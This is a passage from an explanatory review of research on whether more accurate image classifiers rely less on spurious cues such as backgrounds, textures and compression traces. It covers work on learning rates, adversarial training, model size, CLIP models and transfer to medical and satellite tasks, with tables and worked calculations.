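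No single preference predicted all four, and several trends differed between the adversarially trained networks and the rest. For example, among the other networks, those with a stronger shape bias recognized drawings moderately better. Among the adversarially trained ones, performance first rose with shape bias and then fell.

These results show that the training method can change a classifier a great deal. With the architecture fixed and all the pictures derived from ImageNet, top-1 accuracy ranged from 54.5% to 80.3% and shape bias from 0.13 to 0.81. The network with a shape bias of 0.81 was trained only on pictures with altered textures, which is arguably a change of data, but the highest shape bias among the other networks was still 0.72. The results don't directly measure reliance on spurious associations, because shape and texture can each be core or spurious, as the dispute over texture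 bias showed.

ImageNet-A, the set of photographs that fooled ResNet-50 networks, comes closer to a test of spurious cues. Two of the newer recipes, A1 and A1H, both reach 80.1% on ImageNet but score 11.0% and 15.2% on ImageNet-A, a difference too large to be due to chance. So networks with the same architecture, data source and ImageNet accuracy can still differ on pictures that mislead classifiers. It's less clear that spurious associations cause the difference, since the error-sorting program attributed few of the errors on these photographs to such associations.

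### Changing the learning rate

Two training methods can differ in dozens of ways, so it helps to change one setting at a time. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* varies only the learning rate, which controls how far the network's weights move at each training step.

In one of its tasks, networks learn to recognise handwritten digits, and the digit has its usual colour in 97.5% of the training images. In another, each image combines a small photograph with a digit. The photograph determines the label, but the digit usually matches the label too and is easier to learn. In the test images for both tasks, the easy cue (colour in the first task, the digit in the second) is unrelated to the label. In a third task, networks classify photographs of celebrities, and the score is worst-group accuracy. The table gives the lowest and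 highest average scores across the learning rates tested.

| Task | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Coloured digits | ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Coloured digits | ResNet-50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Photographs with digits | fully connected | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| Photographs with digits | ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Celebrities | Swin Transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

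Higher learning rates generally gave better results, up to the point where training became unstable. The effect was large for the ResNets and almost absent for one fully connected network, which has no convolutions. Most of the networks trained until they classified every training image correctly, so how well they fit the training data doesn't explain the differences.

In the researchers' explanation, networks learn easy cues first. At that stage, a network that decides by colour misclassifies only the few digits with unusual colours. A large learning rate makes its logits grow quickly, so it becomes very confident in all its answers, including the wrong ones. When the logits grow by a factor of k, the loss on a wrong answer grows roughly in proportion to k, while the loss on a right answer shrinks exponentially with k.

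Suppose a two-class network misclassifies two images in a batch of 100, both because of their unusual colours, and its chosen class always leads by 2 logit points. The loss is log(1 + e²) ≈ 2.13 on each wrong answer and log(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.13 on each right one, so the two mistakes make up about 25% of the batch's loss. If the logits triple, the losses become about 6.0 and 0.0025, and the two mistakes make up 98%. The next update will then mostly correct those two mistakes.

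In the experiments, networks in which such images reached a larger share of the loss during training did better on the test images, as this explanation predicts. But the learning rate also changes many other things, so the correlation doesn't prove that this mechanism is responsible.

Tuning other training settings gave accuracy nearly as high as tuning the learning rate. With ResNet-18 on the coloured digits, tuning the learning rate gave at most 92.2% in a separate set of runs. Tuning the batch size, the momentum (how much each update carries over from earlier ones), the penalties on large weights or the loss function instead gave between 89.7% and 91.8%. The paper favours large learning rates partly because they also make the networks easier to compress. The more important result for reliance on spurious cues is that many ordinary settings make a large difference when the data stays the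 same.

### How far the result extends to ImageNet

The evidence is weaker on ordinary photographs. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of very small pictures, higher learning rates improved accuracy and reduced the share of the prediction that an attribution method assigned to the background. The training differed only in the learning rate, but someone who compared the networks without knowing this might conclude that higher accuracy had reduced the reliance on backgrounds.

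On ImageNet, they trained ResNet-18 networks at different rates and report the same benefits. But accuracy changed by only about a point and a half, from roughly 62.5% to 64%. The main measure of core features was class selectivity, which for one neuron is

selectivity = ρ × (π_max − π_rest) / (π_max + π_rest),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Here π_max is the neuron's average output for the class that activates it most, π_rest is its average output for the other classes, and ρ is the share of that class's images on which it is active. A neuron that averages 4 on hummingbirds and 1 on everything else, and is active on 80% of hummingbird images, has a selectivity of 0.8 × 3/5 = 0.48.

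In the coloured-digit test, a neuron that responds to colour has low selectivity because every colour appears with every digit. In ImageNet's validation images, feeders still tend to appear with hummingbirds, so a neuron that responds to feeders would seem selective for hummingbirds, and higher selectivity could mean a stronger spurious association. The researchers also show maps of the pixels that influenced some ImageNet predictions, but they didn't remove or replace any cues. They therefore have good evidence that learning rate changes reliance on one strong, easy cue, but little direct evidence of how much it changes reliance on ImageNet's many weaker ones.

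### Why many models may be few data points

A correlation across 48 networks may be weaker evidence than it sounds, because networks from the same family tend to share strengths and weaknesses. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* reports results for individual networks, so we can check how much this matters for the relationship between ImageNet accuracy and shape bias.

| Networks | Number | Rank correlation |
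|---|---|---|
| One adversarial-training recipe | 15 | −0.99 |
| All other networks | 33 | −0.66 |
| All other networks without the newer recipes | 23 | −0.28 |
| Newer recipes only | 10 | +0.12 |

The 15 networks in the first row differ only in the kind and strength of the malicious changes made to their training images. Their near-perfect correlation shows the effect of varying those changes, and another such network would add little evidence. Gavrikov and Keuper point out that these networks are extremely homogeneous.

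The other 33 also seem to show a clear trend, much of which comes from ten networks with newer training recipes, all with fairly high accuracy and low shape bias. Among the remaining 23, the correlation is weak enough that unrelated numbers would produce one at least as far from zero about 20% of the time. Shape bias differs from reliance on spurious cues, but the same problem could affect any comparison that includes many versions of a few networks.

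If m networks from one family have correlated deviations, with correlation c between any two, they say as much about an average as

m / (1 + (m − 1)c)

independent networks. With ten networks and a correlation of 0.8, this is only 1.2. The formula doesn't apply directly to the slope of a trend, but significance tests for a slope also go wrong when they treat related networks as independent. A safer test would treat each family as one unit. Li's comparison of background pairings, which took each classifier from a different architecture family, comes closer to this, although some of those classifiers still shared extra training data.

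### Narrow ranges and different scales

The last row of the table illustrates another problem. The ten newer recipes range from 77.6% to 80.3% in accuracy, and over such a narrow range, small differences between recipes can hide a real trend. Suppose the correlation between accuracy and reliance is r across a wide range of classifiers. If a study includes only classifiers whose accuracies have u times the original standard deviation, and the trend is a straight line with constant scatter, the expected correlation is

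r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

With r = −0.8 and u = 0.25, this gives −0.32. A study of a dozen classifiers would usually fail to distinguish that from zero, even though the underlying slope is the same, so the lack of a trend among the best classifiers is weak evidence that higher accuracy has stopped reducing reliance. But a wide range of accuracy also has a disadvantage, because it usually mixes old and new training recipes, small and large datasets, and different architectures.

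The trend can also change direction depending on the scale used to measure accuracy. Suppose one classifier correctly labels 80% of images with a spurious cue and 60% of those without it, while a better one correctly labels 95% and 77%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 18. But researchers often study robustness on a log-odds scale, where an accuracy of p becomes log(p/(1 − p)). This scale stretches differences near 100%, so the gap grows from 0.98 to 1.74. Moayeri and colleagues used ordinary percentages to judge which classifiers departed from the trend, unlike the earlier work that gave them the idea. On a log-odds scale, some classifiers might move from one side of the trend to the other.

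### A comparison that would isolate accuracy

Researchers can raise accuracy only indirectly, such as by using more data, a larger network or longer training, and each of these changes may affect reliance in its own way. To separate the effect of accuracy from the effects of these changes, they would have to raise accuracy in several ways, changing one thing at a time.

For example, researchers could train a small and a large version of both a convolutional network and a transformer, on either ImageNet or a larger dataset, with either an old or a new recipe. They should train each of these 16 combinations several times from different random weights. If accuracy itself reduces reliance, a 3-point gain in accuracy should reduce it by about the same amount whether the gain comes from size, data or the recipe. If the larger dataset reduces reliance much more than a larger network with the same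 accuracy does, accuracy isn't the main cause.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) plots measures of model quality against accuracy, such as the accuracy lost when an image's background is replaced with one from another class. It also marks each model's training-set size, training strategy and type of architecture. This makes it easier to see whether a trend exists among models that share one of these traits, though the groups may still differ in ways that the markers don't show.

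Researchers can also separate trends within groups from differences between them by fitting

reliance = a_g + b × accuracy,

where each group g of models has its own constant a_g but all the groups share the slope b. In the example of six classifiers at the start of the section, b is zero, because the constants account for the entire difference between the groups. For this to work on real classifiers, each group must contain a reasonable range of accuracies. Researchers could widen the range by including networks from earlier stages of training, but a half-trained network may use different cues from a finished one with the same accuracy, since networks learn easy cues first.

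The comparison would also need to separate the amount of data from its content. One training set could add suitably labeled photographs of feeders without birds, while another adds the same number of unrelated photographs. If only the first reduces reliance on feeders, the content of the added photographs matters more than their number.

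## Where higher accuracy does not bring less reliance

Despite the general trend, a classifier can become more accurate without relying less on spurious cues, and sometimes by relying on them more. This happens most easily when the test images contain the same cues as the training images. Some of those cues are hard for people to see.

### Frequency shortcuts

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies, from broad changes in brightness to fine stripes. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025, *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*) searched for "frequency shortcuts", small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class. Most of these shortcuts correspond to textures.

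There are too many possible sets to test them all, so the search has six rounds. In each round, the program samples random sets containing 60% of the remaining frequencies, removes everything else from the training images, and records the network's loss on each class. It continues from the sets with the lowest loss, and about 5% (0.6⁶) of the frequencies remain at the end. A class counts as having a shortcut if the network recognises more than a chosen share of its images from those frequencies alone.

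Wang and colleagues found such classes in all four networks they tested, two ResNets and two transformers. The strongest case was "window screen", where ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the ordinary test images but 94% of the filtered ones. The 94% figure may exaggerate the shortcut, because the measure counts only pictures of window screens, and filtering could make pictures of other things look like window screens too. An earlier study, *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023), illustrates this problem with a VGG-16 that recognised 70% of container ships from a few frequencies but also mistook 42% of other pictures for container ships.

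Whether frequency shortcuts seem harmful depends on the test set. The networks recognised classes with shortcuts better than the other classes on ImageNet's own test images, on ImageNet-v2 (newer photographs collected in the same way) and on ImageNet-C (which adds noise, blur and weather effects). They recognised classes with shortcuts worse than the others on ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons, paintings and toys. The first three test sets mostly preserve the textures of the training photographs, while cartoons usually don't.

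A good score on new photographs therefore doesn't show that a network could classify them without the texture. CCT, one of the transformers, had the most classes with shortcuts, yet it scored 57.7% on ImageNet-C, against 48.9% for a ResNet-50 with almost the same ImageNet accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that frequency shortcuts do little harm if the network learns other features as well.

However, these results don't show that the shortcuts caused the higher accuracy, because a class with a distinctive texture may simply be easier to recognise. A frequency shortcut also doesn't have to involve a spurious association. The mesh of a window screen, for example, is a core feature, like a zebra's stripes.

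### Traces of the camera and the file format

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image-processing software leave in a picture's pixels. These traces, such as those left by compression, are clearly not part of the object, but they can help to predict its class because pictures of one class often come from similar sources.

To test whether networks use them, the researchers recompressed ImageNet's training images with 22 JPEG settings, assigning one setting to each class. Each image received its class's setting with probability *p* and a random setting otherwise. They then trained a ResNet-50 at each of several values of *p*. Accuracy rose with *p* on validation images recompressed by the same rule as the training images. On the original validation images, accuracy hardly changed at low values of *p* and fell at high values.

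This is unusually clear evidence that a spurious cue can raise a benchmark score, because the researchers controlled the cue without changing the objects. The networks with the strongest spurious association would have seemed the best if judged only on the matching test images.

The natural correlation in ImageNet is much weaker. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between compression and class is 0.047 for ImageNet's thousand classes and 0.067 for ImageNet-21k. Stojnić and colleagues tested released networks pretrained on each dataset, classifying each test image by comparing its features with those of labelled images. In one condition, only the labelled images of the right class had the same processing as the test image, and in the other, only those of the wrong classes did. A network that ignores processing would be equally accurate in both. Despite the weak correlations, the gap in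 accuracy between the conditions was larger with ImageNet-21k pretraining for all four designs tested.

The pretraining that improved scores on feeders, flags and similar cues in Spurious ImageNet seems to increase reliance on camera and compression traces. The researchers attribute this to the stronger correlation in ImageNet-21k, but the two datasets differ in many other ways, and the training recipes differed slightly.

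Training on captions doesn't avoid the problem. The researchers trained CLIP-style networks on three sets of 6.4 million web images, chosen to differ in how strongly camera settings correlated with the topic of the caption. The network trained on the set with the strongest correlation was the most affected by camera traces and the worst at recognising ImageNet classes.

Some of this reliance is easy to remove. Randomly blurring training images, changing their colours and converting some to greyscale greatly reduced sensitivity to camera and compression traces. Reducing reliance on one kind of trace also tended to reduce reliance on others, whereas Li and colleagues found that reducing reliance on a watermark or other visible cue could increase reliance on another.

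### Adversarial training

Improving a classifier by a standard other than ordinary accuracy can also increase its reliance on spurious associations. Adversarial training slightly changes each training image to raise the network's loss, then trains the network on the changed image. This makes the network more accurate on images altered in this way. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training also makes networks rely more on backgrounds.

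They explain this with a linear model that predicts a number *y* from a weighted sum of features, ⟨x, θ⟩. If an attacker can change the features by any δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, the largest error the attacker can cause is

|y − ⟨x, θ⟩| + ε‖θ‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The model therefore has to keep ‖θ‖_q small as well as predict accurately. Under an ℓ₂ attack, which limits the overall size of the change, ‖θ‖_q is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Under an ℓ∞ attack, which limits the change to each feature separately, it is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

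Suppose a spurious feature is an exact copy of a core feature. Putting a weight of 1 on the core feature gives a penalty of ε under either an ℓ₂ or an ℓ∞ attack. Splitting the weight equally between the two features gives the same predictions and reduces the ℓ₂ penalty to 0.71ε, but leaves the ℓ∞ penalty at ε. If the spurious feature is three times as large as the core feature, a weight of 1/3 on it alone gives the same predictions, and both penalties fall to 0.33ε.

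In the linear model, ℓ₂ adversarial training increases reliance on spurious features regardless of their scale. ℓ∞ adversarial training does so only if the spurious features have a larger scale than the core features, because the attacker then needs a bigger change to disrupt them.

The researchers tested twenty adversarially trained networks, covering two sizes of ResNet, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ attacks, and five attack strengths. Across five benchmarks, including ImageNet-9 and Waterbirds, these networks generally relied more on spurious features than ordinary ones did, especially after ℓ₂ training. However, the ℓ∞ networks had high relative core sensitivity on Salient ImageNet. The researchers attribute this exception to the diversity of the data, which weakens the link between class and background. That explanation would fit the scale condition.

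The evidence from ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed in people's homes, is less convincing. Adversarially trained networks kept a smaller fraction of their ImageNet accuracy than standard networks did on ObjectNet, but not on ImageNet-C, where the usual backgrounds remain. But ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects. A less accurate network can also keep a smaller fraction of its accuracy without relying more on backgrounds. If every network lost 40 percentage points, one that started at 76% would keep 47% of its accuracy, and one that started at 60% would keep 33%.

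Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate on ordinary images, so their greater reliance on spurious associations doesn't contradict the general trend. But it means that "better" has to refer to a particular measure, and that an ordinary ResNet-50 might have fewer or weaker associations with backgrounds than the robust ones used for the two best-known counts of spurious associations.

### Larger models and small groups

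Making a model larger usually improves its average accuracy, but can make it less accurate on images where a spurious cue is misleading. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. Their two tasks were recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, where few of the blond people are men, and recognising waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset, where few of the waterbirds appear on land. They gave the rare groups extra weight in training so that every group contributed equally to the loss.

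| Task | Model | Error on the worst group in training | Error on the worst group in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | smallest ResNet-10 | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| Blond hair | large ResNet-10s | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | models with zero training error | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error fell as the models grew, so someone who looked only at average accuracy would have chosen the larger ones.

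Sagawa and colleagues argue that this happens because a large model can memorise the training images its general rule gets wrong, and training favours rules that leave few images to memorise. Suppose 900 of 1,000 training images have a matching background and 100 do not. A rule based on the background leaves 100 images to memorise. If the bird's features are hard to read and identify it correctly only 80% of the time, a rule based on them leaves 200. A large model would then learn the background and memorise the 100 exceptions, but this doesn't help it classify new images of waterbirds on land. A small model can't memorise the exceptions, so the extra weight on them in training pushes it to rely on the bird's features.

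The same arithmetic suggests when making a model larger should stop hurting its accuracy on the worst group. With 500 images of each kind, the background rule would leave 500 images to memorise, more than the bird rule's 200. If the bird's features were 95% reliable, the bird rule would leave only 50, fewer than the background rule's 100 even in the unbalanced data. In simulations, Sagawa and colleagues likewise found that larger models did worse on the worst group only when the majority was large enough and the spurious feature was informative enough compared with the core feature. When the groups were the same size, larger models did best.

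The result also depends on the extra weighting. Without it, models of every size did badly on the worst group. In the Waterbirds experiment, every model used the output of the same fixed ResNet-18, and a "larger" model was one that received more random combinations of those features. A larger pretrained network may extract better features of the bird, so using the background would help less. This may be why Ghosal and Li found that larger networks did better on the worst group of Waterbirds after pretraining on ImageNet-21k.

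### When benchmark accuracy and shifted accuracy disagree

Accuracy on shifted images, where the usual cues are less reliable, sometimes falls as benchmark accuracy rises. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) report such cases in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. The two accuracies often rise together, however, and Teney and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Miller and colleagues that found an almost systematic linear relationship between them after rescaling.

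A hypothetical example shows how both can happen. In a two-class task, a classifier classifies some images by the background and the rest by the object. The background suggests the right class in 95% of benchmark images but only 50% of shifted ones.

| Classifier | Images decided by background | Accuracy when deciding by object | Benchmark accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 90% | 91% | 82% |
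| Uses the background more | 60% | 90% | 93% | 66% |
| Recognises objects better | 20% | 92.5% | 93% | 84% |

Both changes raise benchmark accuracy by two points, but one lowers accuracy on the shifted data by 16 points and the other raises it by two. Using the background more raises benchmark accuracy only because the background predicts the label there better than the classifier's recognition of the object does. If the classifier recognised the object 97% of the time, using the background more would lower both accuracies.

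Most of Teney and colleagues' evidence comes from Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from different hospitals. They took ten copies of one network, trained from different random starts, and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every copy, more passes slightly raised accuracy on the benchmark but lowered it on the shifted images. The pattern became much clearer when they added classifiers trained to use different features from one another.

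The reversal disappeared when the researchers plotted all ten copies together and included only the classifiers trained for ten passes. Accuracy on shifted data then varied widely between copies with almost the same benchmark accuracy. The researchers argue that earlier studies missed such reversals because they mainly compared finished networks with different architectures, which often have similar weaknesses. They also tested five other datasets with ordinary training methods and found reversals on four, including Waterbirds.

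The size of the shift and the choice of models therefore seem to separate these findings from Miller and colleagues'. In a mild shift, most cues that worked on the benchmark still work, so a classifier that improves on one set of images usually improves on the other. For that relationship to reverse, a cue must help on the benchmark and mislead, or at least stop helping, on the shifted images. The choice of models matters because object recognition may account for most of the difference between an old network and a much better new one, while reliance on spurious cues can account for most of the difference between versions of one network with similar benchmark accuracies.

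The two findings are compatible because a linear trend across architectures doesn't establish whether training a particular network for longer will reduce its reliance on backgrounds. The version of that network with the highest benchmark accuracy could even be the one that relies on backgrounds most.

### CLIP and animals in unusual places

CLIP models generally did well on tests built from ImageNet's spurious cues, but those tests could miss associations specific to web data. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) therefore built a test, CounterAnimal, from the mistakes of a CLIP model.

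They collected photographs of animals from iNaturalist, a website where people record wildlife, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. They kept 45 classes in which one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32, varied in accuracy by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. In each class, photographs with the background on which the model was most accurate became the "easy" group, and those with the background on which it was least accurate became the "hard" group. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

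| Model | Training images | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 400 million | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION, 2 billion | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DataComp, 1 billion | 80.4% | 64.2% | 16.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp, 1 billion | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
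| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Larger CLIP models and those trained on more carefully filtered data, such as DataComp, generally had smaller drops. Adding data alone helped little. Moving from 400 million to 2 billion LAION images reduced the drop by less than a point for ViT-B/16, and even that probably overstates the benefit, because the classes were selected using a model trained on the smaller set.

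Within each family, more accurate models still lose less accuracy. The rank correlation between accuracy on the easy photographs and the drop is −0.92 for the 21 CLIP models and −0.97 for the 15 ImageNet networks. The trend is a weaker guide when comparing models across the two families, because a CLIP model can lose considerably more than an ImageNet network with similar accuracy on the easy photographs. For example, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scores 85.4% on them and loses 15.1 points, while the ImageNet ViT-B/16 scores 85.0% and loses 10.0 points.

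The researchers conclude that ImageNet networks are more robust to these cues. But they chose the classes based on a CLIP model's failures, which makes CLIP models look worse, as happened to BEE's reference model. The test shows that CLIP models have spurious associations of their own, but it doesn't show that they have more than ImageNet networks do.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) also question how much of the drop comes from backgrounds. In *Concept Regions Matter*, they grouped similar patches of each image, hid one group at a time from CLIP, and measured how much the image's match with the predicted class fell. They called an error background-driven if the most important regions lay mainly in the background. For a CLIP ViT-B/16, 6.2% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard ones met this definition.

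Background accounted for similar shares of the errors, but the model made more errors on the hard photographs (46.6% against 32.1%), so background-driven errors rose from about 2.0 to 3.4 per hundred photographs. This increase explains only a tenth of the 14.5-point difference, and most errors were confusions between similar animals. The method may miss part of the background's effect, though. If the model mistakes a jaguar on an unusual background for a cheetah, the important region could still be the animal, even though the model would have been right on the usual background.

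*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) also supports the objection. It tested two strong CLIP models with a method designed to isolate the object from its background, and the gap between the groups stayed almost the same, at about 10 points for one model and 6 for the other. The hard photographs may be harder because the objects in them differ in pose, size or visibility.

Agarwal and colleagues also built a test by using an image editor to put objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings, such as a beach or a kitchen. They compared 18 models from the CLIP and related SigLIP families. The share of errors driven by the background doesn't fall with accuracy on these pictures. Its rank correlation with accuracy is +0.31, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Multiplying each model's share by its error rate gives the number of background-driven errors, which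 has a rank correlation of −0.43 with accuracy. As in the error-sorting studies, the number of these errors seems to fall somewhat as accuracy rises, but their share does not.

A more accurate model can make more background-driven errors. OpenAI's ViT-B/32 had the lowest accuracy of all the models, 47.9%, and made about 7 such errors per hundred pictures, while a SigLIP2 model with 63.3% accuracy made about 9. Shrinking the objects roughly doubled the share of errors driven by the background for most models, including the largest.

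Larger models do better on some spurious associations found by other means. *From What to How* (2025) tested CLIP models on cues found inside CLIP and on 50 that Neuhaus and colleagues had found in an ImageNet network. The larger models were consistently better at distinguishing pictures of a class from pictures that showed only a misleading cue.

### New tasks outside ImageNet

A network may be better at ImageNet without being better at other tasks. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) took 19 networks with ImageNet accuracies from about 57% to 83% and trained each one further on six practical tasks, tuning the training settings separately for each network. The table shows how many points, out of 100, the score on each task rose for every ten points of ImageNet accuracy among networks above 70%.

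| Task | Gain per ten points on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in cells | 2.9 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | 1.1 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.5 |
| Identifying cassava leaf diseases | 0.2 |
| Grading eye disease caused by diabetes | 0.1 |
| Classifying land in satellite images | 0.0 |

On four of the six tasks, better ImageNet networks brought little or no improvement. For satellite images, this may be because even the weakest networks scored about 98%, which left little room to improve. But there was room to improve on the eye disease task, where changing the colours and geometry of the training images raised the score by about 3 points.

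These results are sometimes relevant to shortcuts but don't measure them. Some of the progress on ImageNet could have come from better use of cues that are common in web photographs but useless in retinal scans. It could equally have come from better recognition of dog breeds, which is also useless for retinal scans but has nothing to do with spurious associations. Fang and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations because they didn't add, remove or replace any cue.

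The tasks where accuracy improved also do not show that reliance fell. The camera-trap test used photographs from the same locations as the training set. If one camera mostly photographs deer, a network could identify deer by the trees behind them and still be right on the test. The eye scans came from several clinics and cameras, and the researchers split them at random, so any link between a clinic's equipment and the severity of its patients' disease would appear in both the training and test sets. A network that learned such a link would score better on this test but might fail at a new clinic.
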